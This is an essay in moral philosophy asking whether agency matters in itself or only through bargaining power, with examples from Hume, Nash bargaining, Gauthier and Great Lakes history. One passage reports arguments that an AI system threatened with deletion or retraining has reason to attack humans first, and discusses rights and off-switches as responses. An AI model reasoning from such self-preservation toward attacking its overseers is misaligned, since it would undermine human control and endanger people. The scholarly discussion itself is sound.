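# Does agency matter morally in itself, or only because agents can bargain and cooperate?

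## What is the difference between valuing agency in itself and valuing it as a means?

Agency is the capacity to set goals and pursue them by choosing among actions in light of information. Moral philosophers disagree about why an agent's goals should matter to others. On one account, they matter because of what the agent can do for or to others, such as making and keeping deals or resisting when ignored. Strategic compromise is giving weight to another agent's goals because doing so serves one's own. On a rival account, agency matters whether or not anyone gains by respecting it. The two accounts are easy to confuse because they recommend much the same conduct towards an agent with something to offer, but only the second still gives a reason to consider an agent's goals once it has lost its power to bargain.

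Something similar happened around the Great Lakes of North America. In *The Middle Ground*, White (1991) describes a long accommodation between the region's Algonquian peoples and first the French, then the British, between 1650 and 1815. Imperial power weakened with distance, and upriver from Montreal Europeans "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them". Europeans needed them as allies, trading partners and neighbours. So each side tried to persuade the other by appealing to what it thought the other valued, and was often wrong. White does not romanticise the arrangement, which could be violent. It also involved more than haggling. In *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?*, Deloria (2006) complains that readers have reduced the idea to two-party compromise and overlooked the new customs that the two sides produced together. But he too thinks the middle ground depended on a rough equality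 of power.

When the British acquired France's territory in 1763, they rejected mediation until an uprising led by the Ottawa chief Pontiac persuaded them to resume it, as the US National Park Service recounts in *Erosion of the Middle Ground*. The treaty that ended the War of 1812 also ended Native peoples' ability to play one empire off against another. British economic interests were shifting from furs, a trade in which Native suppliers were central, to grain and raw materials, as Kiel explains in *Re-drawing the Line*. With the British gone, the Americans saw little need for Native allies. Land cessions and a policy of removal followed. White concludes that the accommodation dissolved when Native peoples could no longer force whites into it.

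These peoples were no less agents after those events than before. They planned, governed themselves and wanted their land as much as ever, and the Park Service notes that they still had power over their own fate. But others now offered less in return for their cooperation. Anyone who thinks that bargaining power is the only reason to give an agent moral consideration has to accept that the Americans of 1820 had less reason to respect these peoples than the French of 1700 had. Most readers will find that repellent, which is some evidence that they think more than bargaining power matters. It is weak evidence that they value agency in itself, however, because these peoples could also suffer, and concern about suffering might explain the whole reaction.

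### Three grades of agency

Part of the difficulty is the word "agent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* mentions a very broad sense before turning to narrower ones. In the broad sense, anything that brings about a change in something else is an agent, including rain, to which nobody has moral obligations. The encyclopedia's entry on action draws a more useful distinction, on which ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense that a fire does not. Agency in this narrower sense comes in at least three grades.

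The lowest level of agency is goal pursuit, in which a system steers towards some outcome and adjusts its behaviour as information comes in. The system does not need to mentally represent the outcome, and some philosophers argue that simple organisms are genuine agents even though they have no mental representations.

The next level is having preferences. An agent at this level wants some things more than others, has beliefs about how to get them, and acts because of those wants and beliefs. The standard theory of action belongs here. On this theory, roughly, an action is intentional if the right desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. Philosophers disagree about which creatures have such attitudes. Donald Davidson, whose work laid the basis for the theory, thought that only language users do. Others credit an animal with desires and beliefs wherever that best explains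 its behavior.

The highest grade of agency is rational self-government, where the agent also judges its own desires. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that this capacity separates persons from other agents. A person can have second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. For example, a smoker who wants a cigarette may also want to stop wanting one. Michael Bratman's version relies on standing policies about which desires to treat as reasons. These policies help make someone the same agent over time.

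Bargaining requires more than the lowest grade of agency. Locusts pursue food and can ruin a harvest, and a farmer may plan around them but can't bargain with them. An agent needs preferences to weigh an offer. It probably also needs either something like Bratman's policies or a reason to fear the consequences if it is to keep its side of a deal after the other side has done its part.

Anyone arguing about the moral weight of agency has to say how much agency they mean, because writers with different grades in mind will misunderstand each other. Suppose someone claims that agency matters for its own sake, and by agency she means self-government. Her claim implies nothing about ants. If she also thinks that nothing else matters, her view excludes newborn babies, which is a more serious problem. A critic who takes agency to mean goal pursuit will think her claim covers ants and perhaps chess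 programs, and will find it absurd. A similar misunderstanding occurs in the philosophy of action. David Velleman complained that the standard theory leaves the agent out, because a person can disown the very desires that move her. Alfred Mele replied that the theory was meant to explain intentional action, not the more refined human kinds.

### Agents, choices and goals

Even with the grade of agency settled, someone who values agency might value the agent, the exercise of its agency, or the fulfilment of its goals. These usually occur together, but they don't have to.

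Valuing a person's agency can mean wanting her to achieve her goals, to pursue them herself, or to survive as an agent, and these aims can conflict. Suppose a woman wants a boat on the water by spring and starts to build one. If a neighbour finishes it overnight, unasked, he fulfils her goal but cuts short the exercise of her agency. If he leaves her to build it and the boat sinks, she has exercised her agency but her goal has failed. If he locks her up, warm and well fed, so that she can never drown, he preserves the agent but stops everything she was trying to do.

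A bargain secures whatever the other party holds out for, whether that is help with a goal or being left alone, so someone who values agency only as a means to bargaining doesn't have to decide which of these matters. Someone who values agency in itself has to identify what is valuable about it before they can say what anyone should do.

The 2009 blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* distinguishes ultimate objects of concern, on whose behalf there are reasons to act, from things that are valued for their own sake but only contribute value to something larger. The boat-builder herself looks like an ultimate object of concern, while her hours of planning and sawing look more like things that make her life, or perhaps the world, better. If agents matter only as contributions to a larger total, then replacing one agent with another just as good loses nothing, which is hard to reconcile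 with acting for the boat-builder's own sake. In the book manuscript *The Natural History of the Good*, Korsgaard (2025) argues that everything good must be good for someone. If she is right, a fulfilled goal has value only if its fulfilment is good for some creature.

Valuing agency also leaves open whether to respect it, by not overriding existing agents, or to promote it, by strengthening existing agents or creating new ones. Philip Pettit, cited on this point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory*, separates values that call for promotion from values that call for some other response. So a person could hold that agency matters for its own sake and still see no reason to create another agent. Classical consequentialists, however, hold that one ought always to do whatever would make things go best, and they think all values call for promotion.

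### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Something has instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it brings about. Money, the standard example, is good because it buys things like houses and coffee, which may themselves be good only for what they lead to. The argument goes that this chain must eventually reach something that is good for its own sake and not just for its results. Philosophers commonly call this kind of value intrinsic or final. Strategic compromise treats another's agency as instrumentally valuable, like money, while the rival account treats it as valuable for its own sake.

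Korsgaard (1983), in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, argued that the contrast between valuing something in itself and valuing it as a means conflates two distinctions. The first concerns the source of a thing's value. An intrinsically good thing has its value in itself, while an extrinsically good thing gets its value from another source. The second concerns whether people value the thing as an end, for its own sake, or as a means. The opposite of "intrinsic" is therefore "extrinsic", not "instrumental", and people may value a thing as an end even though its value comes from outside it. G. E. Moore had held that the goodness of an end does not depend on anyone's interest in it. Korsgaard sides with Kant, whom she reads as holding that rational choice can make a thing good.

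Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts that there are two distinctions but finds the scheme too simple. A man may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, which is neither valuing it for its own sake nor valuing it for its effects. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anybody knew of it. Langton therefore treats the instrumental as one kind of the extrinsic, both among the ways things have value and among the ways people value them. On the amended scheme, the way people value something can also differ from the way it has value. Misers wrongly value money for its own sake, and a schemer may treat a person who has value in herself as a mere tool.

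Some philosophers doubt that there are any extrinsically valuable ends of the kind Korsgaard describes. The usual examples are Abraham Lincoln's pen, one of Princess Diana's dresses and a mink coat, which is Korsgaard's own example. Tucker argues in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that none of the three can have final value. Ruling out these examples would not by itself show that there are no others.

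Agency could matter for its own sake and still owe that value to relationships between agents, which is a position between the two accounts. For example, someone may come to value an old trading partner for his own sake because of their partnership. A stranger with exactly the same abilities would not have that value. When people ask whether agency has "intrinsic value", they nearly always mean to ask whether it matters for its own sake, and that is the sense at issue between the two accounts. Even if agency does matter in this sense, its value might not survive the loss of every relationship.

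### The removal test

A moral patient is a being to whom others owe something for its own sake, while a moral agent is a being that can itself have duties and answer for breaking them. A baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. A moral agent that is not a moral patient is at least conceivable. According to *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, a summary of Jen Semler's paper by the MINT Lab, a philosophy research group, she argues that an entity could be a moral agent without consciousness because it could still act, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons. That would not settle whether anyone owed such an entity anything. A bargainer need not be a moral patient either, since it can be prudent to accommodate something to which one owes nothing.

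We can test whether a person values agency for its own sake by asking them what others would still owe an agent that kept all its goals and abilities but had no way to help anyone, harm anyone or hold out in bargaining.

An agent can lose bargaining power while keeping its abilities, because that power depends on what other people need as well as on what the agent can do. The hunters of the Great Lakes lost bargaining power when buyers turned to grain, even though they still knew how to hunt.

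The test has to remove every way in which the agent is useful or dangerous to others. A powerless agent is still useful if mistreating it would frighten off future partners who are watching, and still dangerous if it may recover its strength and remember. The test should keep past dealings, however, and count them separately. Kiel writes that many Native people felt the British had abandoned them in the peace treaty. If Britain owed its former allies something in 1815, part of that obligation may have come from the alliance, and Britain would not have owed that part to a people that had never fought beside it. Such an obligation can outlast the bargaining power that gave rise to it, so it doesn't prove that agency has value in itself.

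The test shows whether anything remains but not what that depends on, so it cannot by itself distinguish agency from sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Telling them apart takes four cases. The table gives the verdict on each if only bargaining power counted, if only sentience counted, and if only agency counted.

| Does anyone have reason to consider an agent that is... | Only bargaining power counts | Only sentience counts | Only agency counts, for its own sake |
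|---|---|---|---|
| sentient and able to bargain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| sentient and unable to bargain | No | Yes | Yes |
| non-sentient and able to bargain | Yes | No | Yes |
| non-sentient and unable to bargain | No | No | Yes |

The last column assumes that the agent has the level of agency the theory requires. If a theory requires self-government, the answer in that column for a stray cat, which can feel but cannot bargain, would be "no."

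At the height of the fur trade, the Great Lakes peoples had both agency and bargaining power. They belong in the top row, where all the views agree, so their case can't help us choose between them. They later lost much of that power, which moves them towards the second row, though not all the way. This later history still counts against the view that only the ability to bargain matters. But it can't show whether agency or sentience matters, and neither can nearly any other example that people find moving, because the victims can nearly always feel.

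Real bargainers that feel nothing are hard to find. A company signs and honours contracts and presumably has no feelings of its own, but its employees and shareholders do, which muddies intuitions about what others owe the company itself. A clearer case is an imaginary trader that has goals and a good record of keeping its word, but no experience of any kind. Dealing fairly with it makes obvious sense while it can bargain. If it then has nothing left to sell or threaten with but keeps the same goals, only someone who thinks agency matters for its own sake still has a reason to give those goals any weight. Anyone who argued for considering the trader because it could make deals needs a further argument to go on considering it.

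## How does the power to bargain give others a reason to consider an agent?

According to the bargaining argument, if an agent can help or harm others, and adjusts its behaviour to the terms they offer, they have a reason to take its goals into account whether or not they care about those goals. For example, a farmer can bargain with an angry neighbour, who will act differently depending on what the farmer does for him or to him, but not with locusts.

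Thomas Hobbes gave the argument its classic form in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that people without a government are equal in that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining forces with others. Nobody is safe, so each person has reason to give up the freedom to do as they like to others, provided the others give it up too. This reasoning doesn't depend on anyone's worth. Hobbes held that people should acknowledge one another as equals even if nature made them unequal, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms.

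Such agreements are harder to keep than to make, because whoever acts first risks getting nothing in return. Hobbes thought that only a ruler with the power to punish could remove this risk. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither trusts the other to return it, so both lose their harvests. Hume's remedy was milder than Hobbes's. A person who expects to keep dealing with a neighbour can learn to do him a service "without bearing him any real kindness", because he foresees that the neighbour will repay it in order to get another.

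### How much does each side get?

Neither philosopher had a formula for what each party should expect from an agreement, but John Nash supplied one in 1950. His solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallback payoffs, which are what they get if they fail to agree. Nash proved that this is the only solution that meets four conditions. No other possible agreement should make one party better off without making the other worse off. Parties in identical situations should gain equally. The result shouldn't depend on the scale used to measure either party's payoff, or on whether the possible agreements include ones the parties would pass over anyway.

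Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units of some good, and every unit is worth as much to its owner as the last. Call their fallbacks a and b. If the first party gets x, the product of the gains is

(x − a) × (100 − x − b).

The two gains always add up to 100 − a − b, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. So each party gets its fallback plus half of what the agreement adds.

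| Fallbacks of the stronger and weaker party | What agreement adds | Nash's split |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 10 | 40 | 70 and 30 |
| 90 and 0 | 10 | 95 and 5 |
| 100 and 0 | 0 | 100 and 0 |

The weaker party gets the same half of the gain as the stronger one, so its weakness puts it at a disadvantage only through the fallbacks, which are what each party can secure alone. If the fallbacks are 90 units and 0, the stronger party needs help only with the last 10 and gives the weaker party 5 of them in return. If they are 100 and 0, the stronger party needs no help and so has no reason of this kind to offer anything.

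Nash recognised in a second paper in 1953 that a fallback depends on what the parties can do to each other as well as on what each can do alone. With fallbacks of 50 and 10, the split is 70 and 30. If the stronger party credibly threatens to destroy the weaker party's 10 units should the talks fail, the fallbacks become 50 and 0 and the split becomes 75 and 25. The stronger party gains five units without carrying out the threat. This works because the stronger party would lose little by carrying it out. If it would also lose 10 units, the fallbacks would be 40 and 0 and the split would go back to 70 and 30.

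In the theory, a party's fallback need not match what it had before the two sides met. This point is central to Mohseni (2026), *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Suppose the weaker party had 40 units before the stronger one arrived and would keep only 10 after a fight. It will accept 30 and rightly count that as a gain over fighting. The agreement is peaceful and wastes nothing, but the weaker party would have done better if the two had never met. Some of the land cessions around the Great Lakes after 1815 may have been like this.

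### Compromise without sympathy

Two sides can bargain even if each thinks the other's goals are harmful. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, competing with animal welfarists, who want to reduce suffering in the wild even if this means removing most wildlife habitat. Each side has an even chance of winning control of the whole future. If victory counts as 100 and defeat as 0, each can expect 50 from fighting on.

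Tomasik then proposes a deal in which the welfarists get rid of 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, beginning with those that the ecologists care about least, such as insects that large animals can do without. The welfarists also keep some copies of everything. The ecologists might regard this as about 60 per cent as good as winning outright. Each side would then get 60 per cent of the value of winning for certain, instead of an expected 50 per cent.

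Each side gains the extra 10 because the two sides care most about different things. When goals conflict completely, there may be nothing to gain from compromise. If one agent wants only paperclips and another only staples, and neither minds risk, a guaranteed share of the resources is worth no more to them than the equivalent chance of getting everything. Some agents would lose by compromising. If having twice the resources is worth four times as much to an agent, half the resources give it a quarter of the value of having them all, while a coin toss for everything gives it half on average. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

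He says the case for compromise doesn't require anyone to give intrinsic moral weight to what the other side wants. Compromise remains important, he writes, "even when you don't care in the slightest". For example, he has serious reservations about human colonisation of space, but he is willing to let others pursue it because they care about it a lot, and he hopes that in return they will guard against future suffering.

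Tomasik also admits that such bargains are "necessarily weighted by power", and sees no way to avoid this. In an appendix he raises the ecologists' chance of victory to 80 per cent, which makes the fallbacks 80 and 20. He then applies Nash's solution to an illustrative curve of possible deals, and it gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. The welfarists still gain 14 by agreeing, but they get much less than they would at even odds, even though animals suffer as much as before and the welfarists' arguments are no worse.

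In a more uncomfortable example of Tomasik's, a farmer believes that African Americans should be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Tomasik expects that a compromise with the farmer would be more than 99 per cent against slavery, because the anti-slavery side has nearly all the power to shape the future. The outcome is welcome, but it depends on who has power rather than on slavery being wrong, so the same reasoning would have favoured slaveholders wherever they had more power.

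Power in this sense includes being useful to others as well as being able to win a fight, so an agent can improve its position without becoming more dangerous. Suppose the agent that wants paperclips is twice as strong as the one that wants staples. A split in proportion to strength would give the staple-maker a third of the resources. Now suppose the staple-maker discovers a design for staples with room for paperclips inside. It gains nothing from adding the paperclips, so it can demand more than a third of the resources in return for adding them.

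Tomasik observes that people who adopt a compromise for instrumental reasons may easily begin to think of it as right in itself, and that instrumental reciprocity feels from the inside like a sense of fairness. This is a plausible account of how someone might come to value another agent's goals for their own sake, but it doesn't give a person who hasn't made that change a reason to make it.

### Why would anyone keep a bargain?

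Hume's farmers had trouble because one of them had to help first. The prisoner's dilemma describes their problem in numbers. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. In a single round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players get 1 each when they could have had 3.

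Repetition can change this. Suppose the players expect to keep playing indefinitely, and each will respond to any cheating by never cooperating again. Whether that threat is enough to deter cheating depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much a unit of payoff in the next round is worth now. A δ of 0.9 could mean that a player is slightly impatient, or that there is a one in ten chance that play will end before the next round.

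A player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, and the whole series is worth 3/(1 − δ) today. A player who cheats gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If the next round matters at least half as much as this one, two players who care nothing for each other can keep cooperating out of self-interest. But cooperation may never start, because they can also get stuck in mutual cheating, where neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

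The 1 in the denominator is what a cheat receives per round once retaliation begins. If an agent can do little to retaliate, those who cheat it get more than 1. If a cheat still gets 2, the threshold rises to 2/3, and at 2.5 it rises to 0.8. As the figure approaches 3, the threshold approaches 1, so only a player who cares about the future almost as much as the present will cooperate. Above 3, even a perfectly patient player will cheat, because cheating pays more under retaliation than cooperation did. The Great Lakes peoples' power to retaliate weakened in this way once they had no rival empire to turn to.

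Even the prospect of such a change in power can lead to conflict. Mohseni, drawing on political scientists' work on war, notes that a party growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it no longer has to. The declining party may then prefer to act while it still can. In that situation, the same calculation that gave it a reason to consider the other side's interests gives it a reason to attack, because the other side will become more powerful.

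Salib and Goldstein apply this reasoning to AI systems in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026). They argue that current law sets humans and capable AIs with conflicting goals against each other, because owners may delete or retrain such a system at will and the system therefore has reason to strike first. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 1,000 if both attack, 3,000 if neither does, and 5,000 for a successful attack on a peaceful opponent. Rights to make contracts, own property and sue would allow many small trades worth 3 to each side, and after 1,667 trades each would have more than an attack could bring. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious or moral patients. The calculation ignores discounting, which they say would generally just mean more trades. But if each trade is worth δ times the one before it, all the trades together can never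 be worth more than 3/(1 − δ). That exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994, so the argument needs either very patient parties or very frequent trade. Salib and Goldstein also concede that the rights would do nothing for human safety if humans had nothing left to offer, and Mohseni argues that once humans have no leverage over AI, they will stay as well off as before only if its goals are aligned with theirs. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that because a state can dissolve a corporation at its discretion, rights on the corporate model may not secure cooperation when an AI's existence is at stake. They report that others, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, oppose AI rights for fear of making a dangerous system harder to switch off.

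### Players and pieces

Adam Smith criticised the "man of system" who thinks he can arrange the members of a society like pieces on a chessboard, forgetting that "every single piece has a principle of motion of its own". Schmidtz (2016), in *After Solipsism*, develops the point by distinguishing parametric games from strategic games. A parametric game, such as solitaire, has one decision-maker, whose choices can settle the outcome. A strategic game, such as poker, has several, so what comes of a player's move depends on how the others respond. The man of system treats society as a parametric game, although the results of his plan depend on how other people respond to it.

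Generous people can also weaken others' reasons to cooperate. Schmidtz's main target is Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people should prevent bad things whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, unconditional giving encourages a partner to take without giving back, whereas reciprocating, by copying the partner's last move, encourages the partner to cooperate. In Schmidtz's version of the game, a suspect who betrays a silent partner gets ten years off his sentence, while mutual silence takes nine years off each sentence and mutual betrayal takes off one. Betraying a silent partner gains only one extra year, so by the formula for permanent retaliation, cooperation needs a discount factor of only (10 − 9)/(10 − 1), or 1/9.

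Agents also have knowledge that others lack. Farmers know how to grow, store and sell particular crops in particular places. Schmidtz, drawing on Amartya Sen's research on famine, argues that countries free of famine have rules that leave such decisions to the farmers. Similarly, hospitals save lives partly because patients can count on surgeons not to sacrifice one of them to save five others. These are instrumental reasons to respect people's choices, but they go further than the bargaining argument, because a farmer who would never withhold his grain may still grow less of it under a distant official's orders.

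Recognising someone as a player doesn't require respecting him. A card sharp studies what his opponents want and expect in order to take their money. Schmidtz emphasises the strategic reasons for treating people as agents, but he doesn't think people matter only for those reasons. In Singer's best-known example, a child is drowning in a shallow pond. Schmidtz agrees that a passer-by should simply wade in, since nobody there needs to learn to reciprocate. He adds in a footnote that it would be illegitimate to make respect for persons depend on how functional they are.

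### Does a threat entitle anyone to more?

Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, used bargaining theory to work out what would be fair between two neighbours. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet. Both are free only during the same hour each evening, and each can hear the other. Matthew would rather they both play at once than have silence, while Luke would rather have silence. If they fail to agree, both play at once, which bothers Luke more than Matthew, so Matthew has the stronger bargaining position. Braithwaite concluded that Matthew should play on 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

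John Rawls objected in *Justice as Fairness* (1958) that Matthew gets more evenings only because he minds the noise less. If Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, the same reasoning would make it fair for him to drum whenever he liked. Rawls thought this was clearly wrong, and that giving people shares in proportion to their threat advantage could hardly be a principle of fairness. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own talents or social position, and so had no advantage to use in bargaining.

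The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that the outcome of a bargain settles what is just. It doesn't refute the more modest claim that Matthew's position gives Luke a reason to accommodate him. A shopkeeper has a reason to pay a gangster who would otherwise break his windows, but nobody infers that he owes the gangster the money. The bargaining argument alone gives people reasons of this kind. Rawls disagrees with the contractarians, who try to derive morality from agreements that self-interested people would have reason to make, about whether it can also establish obligations.

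One contractarian reply accepts that power affects the terms of agreement. James Buchanan argued in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) that people negotiate from a starting point that reflects what each could take and defend without any rules. If an agreement gives someone much less than he could get by abandoning it, he will want to renegotiate or leave, even if everyone else thinks it is fair. People with more power to threaten others will not keep to a principle that ignores that power unless they already care about fairness.

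David Gauthier tried to remove threats from the bargain. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he held that nobody may count as part of his starting point what he has gained by making others worse off than they would have been in his absence. This rules out the gangster's income and the advantage of the stronger party in the earlier example, who could reduce the weaker one from 40 units to 10 by fighting. If the weaker party's starting point is 40 again and the stronger party's is still 50, splitting the gain equally gives the stronger party 55 and the weaker party 45, instead of 70 and 30.

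Gauthier thought that self-interest itself supports this restriction, because agreements that rest on coercion don't last once the coercion ends. He tells a story of masters who free their slaves and expect them to go on serving voluntarily, under an agreement that reflects the old balance of power. The former slaves soon see no reason to keep it, because it had seemed reasonable only while the masters could coerce them.

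The story works because the masters have already stopped using force. Where coercion is easy and likely to last, the stronger party loses little by relying on it and has no clear self-interested reason to accept Gauthier's restriction. Anyone who insists on the restriction anyway is relying on a moral claim about how the strong may treat the weak, which is the kind of claim the bargain was supposed to produce. Even with the restriction in place, an agent whose cooperation adds nothing has no gain to share in.

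## What happens to those who have nothing to bargain with?

If an agent can neither help nor harm others, bargaining gives them no reason to consider it. David Hume accepted this in the third section of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans. The creatures are so much weaker than humans in body and mind that they cannot resist, and even under the worst provocation could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought that the laws of humanity would require people to treat them gently. But he denied that people would owe them justice, or that the creatures could have a right to anything their masters wanted to take.

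The creatures Hume imagines have agency. They reason, and they resent what others do to them, but they can't do anything about it. Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* (1980) that the *Treatise* lists two conditions for justice, moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness, and that the *Enquiry* adds a third, rough equality in people's power to make their resentment felt. Hobbes had taken such equality for granted.

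Hume thought the case had real examples. He believed that humans stand in this relation to animals. He also wrote that Europeans in the Americas had been tempted to think they stood in the same relation to the native peoples, and had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. "Tempted" implies that they were wrong, but Hume doesn't explain why, and Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, finds it difficult to know how Hume would have supported the charge of injustice. Perhaps Hume meant that the native peoples could in fact resist. If so, the charge fits the Great Lakes at the time of Pontiac's uprising much better than the removals after 1815.

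David Gauthier made a similar concession in *Morals by Agreement*. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". His ban on profiting from threats doesn't help them, because it binds people only towards those they expect to cooperate with. Gauthier told readers who found this counterintuitive to ask what weight an intuition can have if morality is to be part of rational choice (Van Schoelandt, 2022, *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*).

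Most philosophers have drawn the opposite lesson, that a theory with this result can't be a full account of what people owe one another. This is the exclusion objection. The philosopher Allen Buchanan (not the economist James Buchanan) stated it in general terms in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990). If justice is reciprocity, only those who contribute, or could contribute, to a cooperative surplus have a right to share in it. On what he called subject-centred theories, people have basic rights because of their own characteristics, such as their needs, whether or not they are useful or dangerous to anyone.

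Buchanan also argued that the ability to contribute depends partly on a society's form of cooperation. For example, someone who can't walk is much more disabled in a society full of stairs than in one full of ramps (Eriksson 2022, *Sharing with the vulnerable?*). On the bargaining argument, able-bodied people have reason to build the ramps only if the extra contributions the ramps make possible are worth more to them than the ramps cost.

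Those who have nothing to bargain with, such as small children and comatose patients, are hard to include in a contractarian agreement because the other parties would gain nothing by including them. Their inability to consent expressly doesn't matter, as Eggers points out in *Applied ethics*, because modern contractarians rely on a purely hypothetical agreement.

Hume can answer the charge that he leaves the weak with no moral claims because, as Sugden stresses, he holds that obligations of humanity can be just as strict as those of justice. For Hume, a father who neglects his children is as blameworthy as a man who doesn't pay his debts, and a rich man has a moral obligation to share what he doesn't need with people in want. British law at the time required every parish to support its destitute. On Sugden's reading, the two kinds of obligation arise from feelings with different origins.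 Sympathy is enough to explain why people care for children, while respect for property needs a longer explanation that starts from self-interest.

This division of labour is sensible, but accepting it means giving up the claim that bargaining power is the only reason to give an agent moral consideration. Anyone who wants to keep that claim has to show how the bargain itself can include the weak.

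### Friends among the strong

Those who have nothing to bargain with can still benefit if someone with bargaining power cares about them. If a mother counts her disabled son's welfare as part of her own payoff, people who want her cooperation will have to offer terms that are good for him too, even if they don't care about him. Animals benefit in the same way in Tomasik's compromise over wildlife, in which the animal welfarists do the bargaining.

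The protection depends on the friend's bargaining position and lasts only as long as the friendship. Eriksson observes that most parents love their children, but that a severely disabled person may outlive his parents and have no one else. She also worries about how such an arrangement affects the relationship. A person is at another's mercy if his food depends on making the other feel loved and the other loses nothing by mistreating him.

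People can bargain out of malice as well as love. Van Schoelandt notes that some theories of mutual advantage allow the parties to have any preferences, including envy and hatred. If a powerful person wants a helpless group to suffer, others have the same kind of reason to allow it as they have to provide for the disabled son. How well the group fares depends on whether its friends have more to offer than its enemies.

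Even when the friends prevail, those they protect may receive the benefits of justice without being owed them, a distinction Van Schoelandt draws. A man who poisons his neighbour's dog breaks an agreement with the neighbour. If he poisons a stray that nobody loves, he breaks no agreement, though death is no better for the stray than for the pet.

### Vanderschraaf's game

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), Vanderschraaf argued that self-interested people could agree to support others who will never repay them. Theories of mutual advantage usually assume that only contributors may share in what cooperation produces. Vanderschraaf called this the Contribution Requirement and dropped it, requiring contributions only from people who can make them. Eriksson describes the game that Vanderschraaf used to defend this change in his later book, *Strategic Justice* (2019).

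The game has many rounds, and nobody knows which will be the last. In each round, people are paired with new partners. One member of each pair, the provider, produces a good and offers some share of it to the other, the recipient. A recipient who is active that round can accept or reject the offer, and rejecting it destroys the good, leaving both with nothing. An inactive recipient can do neither, so the provider decides how much to give. The roles are assigned at random. Everyone is inactive some of the time, as people are when they are ill or very young, and some people are always inactive.

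Under the rule that providers and active recipients follow, a person becomes guilty by offering less than half to someone innocent. Providers give half to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject any offer from a guilty one. An inactive person can't punish a provider who keeps everything, but the provider's later partners can.

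To compare the possible rules, suppose that a share x of the good is worth √x. The whole good is then worth 1 and half of it about 0.71, because the first half meets the more urgent needs. Now consider someone whose partners are always inactive when he is the provider. If providers share with everyone, he gets 0.71 whether he is providing or inactive. If providers share only with active recipients, he gets 1 when he provides and nothing when he is inactive. Leaving aside the rounds when he is an active recipient, when he gets the same under both rules, sharing with everyone is better for him if he is inactive in more than 1 − 0.7071 = 0.2929 of the remaining rounds. This matches the figure that Eriksson reports from the book.

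In a hypothetical community of 100 people, 10 are permanently inactive. In each round, 50 of the other 90 are providers, 20 are active recipients and 20 are temporarily inactive. The table compares four rules, assuming that active recipients accept whatever the rule gives them.

| Rule for providers | Average payoff to the able | Payoff to the permanently inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.56 | 0 |
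| Share only with active recipients | 0.65 | 0 |
| Share with everyone | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Share with everyone except the permanently inactive | 0.74 | 0 |

The first three rows show Vanderschraaf's result. Able people do better when the rule is to share with everyone than under either of the two greedier rules, because they too are inactive often enough to need help.

The punishments can also sustain the rule. A provider who keeps the whole good gains 0.29 once. After that he gets nothing as a recipient, and active recipients reject his offers, so he profits only when he provides for an inactive partner, which happens in one round out of three. His average payoff falls from 0.71 to 0.33. The threat deters him if his discount factor is at least 0.44, by the method used for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

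Eriksson's objection concerns the last row. The able do better still if they share with one another, including when some of them are sick, but exclude the ten people who will never provide, because the same total is then divided among fewer people. They can enforce this rule with the same punishments by no longer counting it as an offence to give nothing to the permanently inactive. In this example the excluding rule is slightly easier to sustain, since it needs a discount factor of only 0.42. Eriksson says the right system of punishment can make almost any behaviour worthwhile for self-interested people, but she asks why they would set up a system that makes them give something up for no benefit.

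The able might include everyone if they couldn't tell who was permanently inactive, but usually they can. Eriksson suggests that this difficulty may once have mattered, and that humans evolved a general inclination to help the vulnerable because keeping track of who would recover wasn't worth the trouble. That may explain people's generous feelings, but it doesn't give a purely self-interested person who can easily tell the difference a reason to share.

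She considers several ways severely disabled people might contribute after all. Some have great talents, as Stephen Hawking did. Others might increase general trust, although able people can do that too. Everyone can contribute by obeying the law, but nobody has a reason to offer anything in return for the obedience of a person who couldn't do much damage by breaking it. Each suggestion covers only some severely disabled people.

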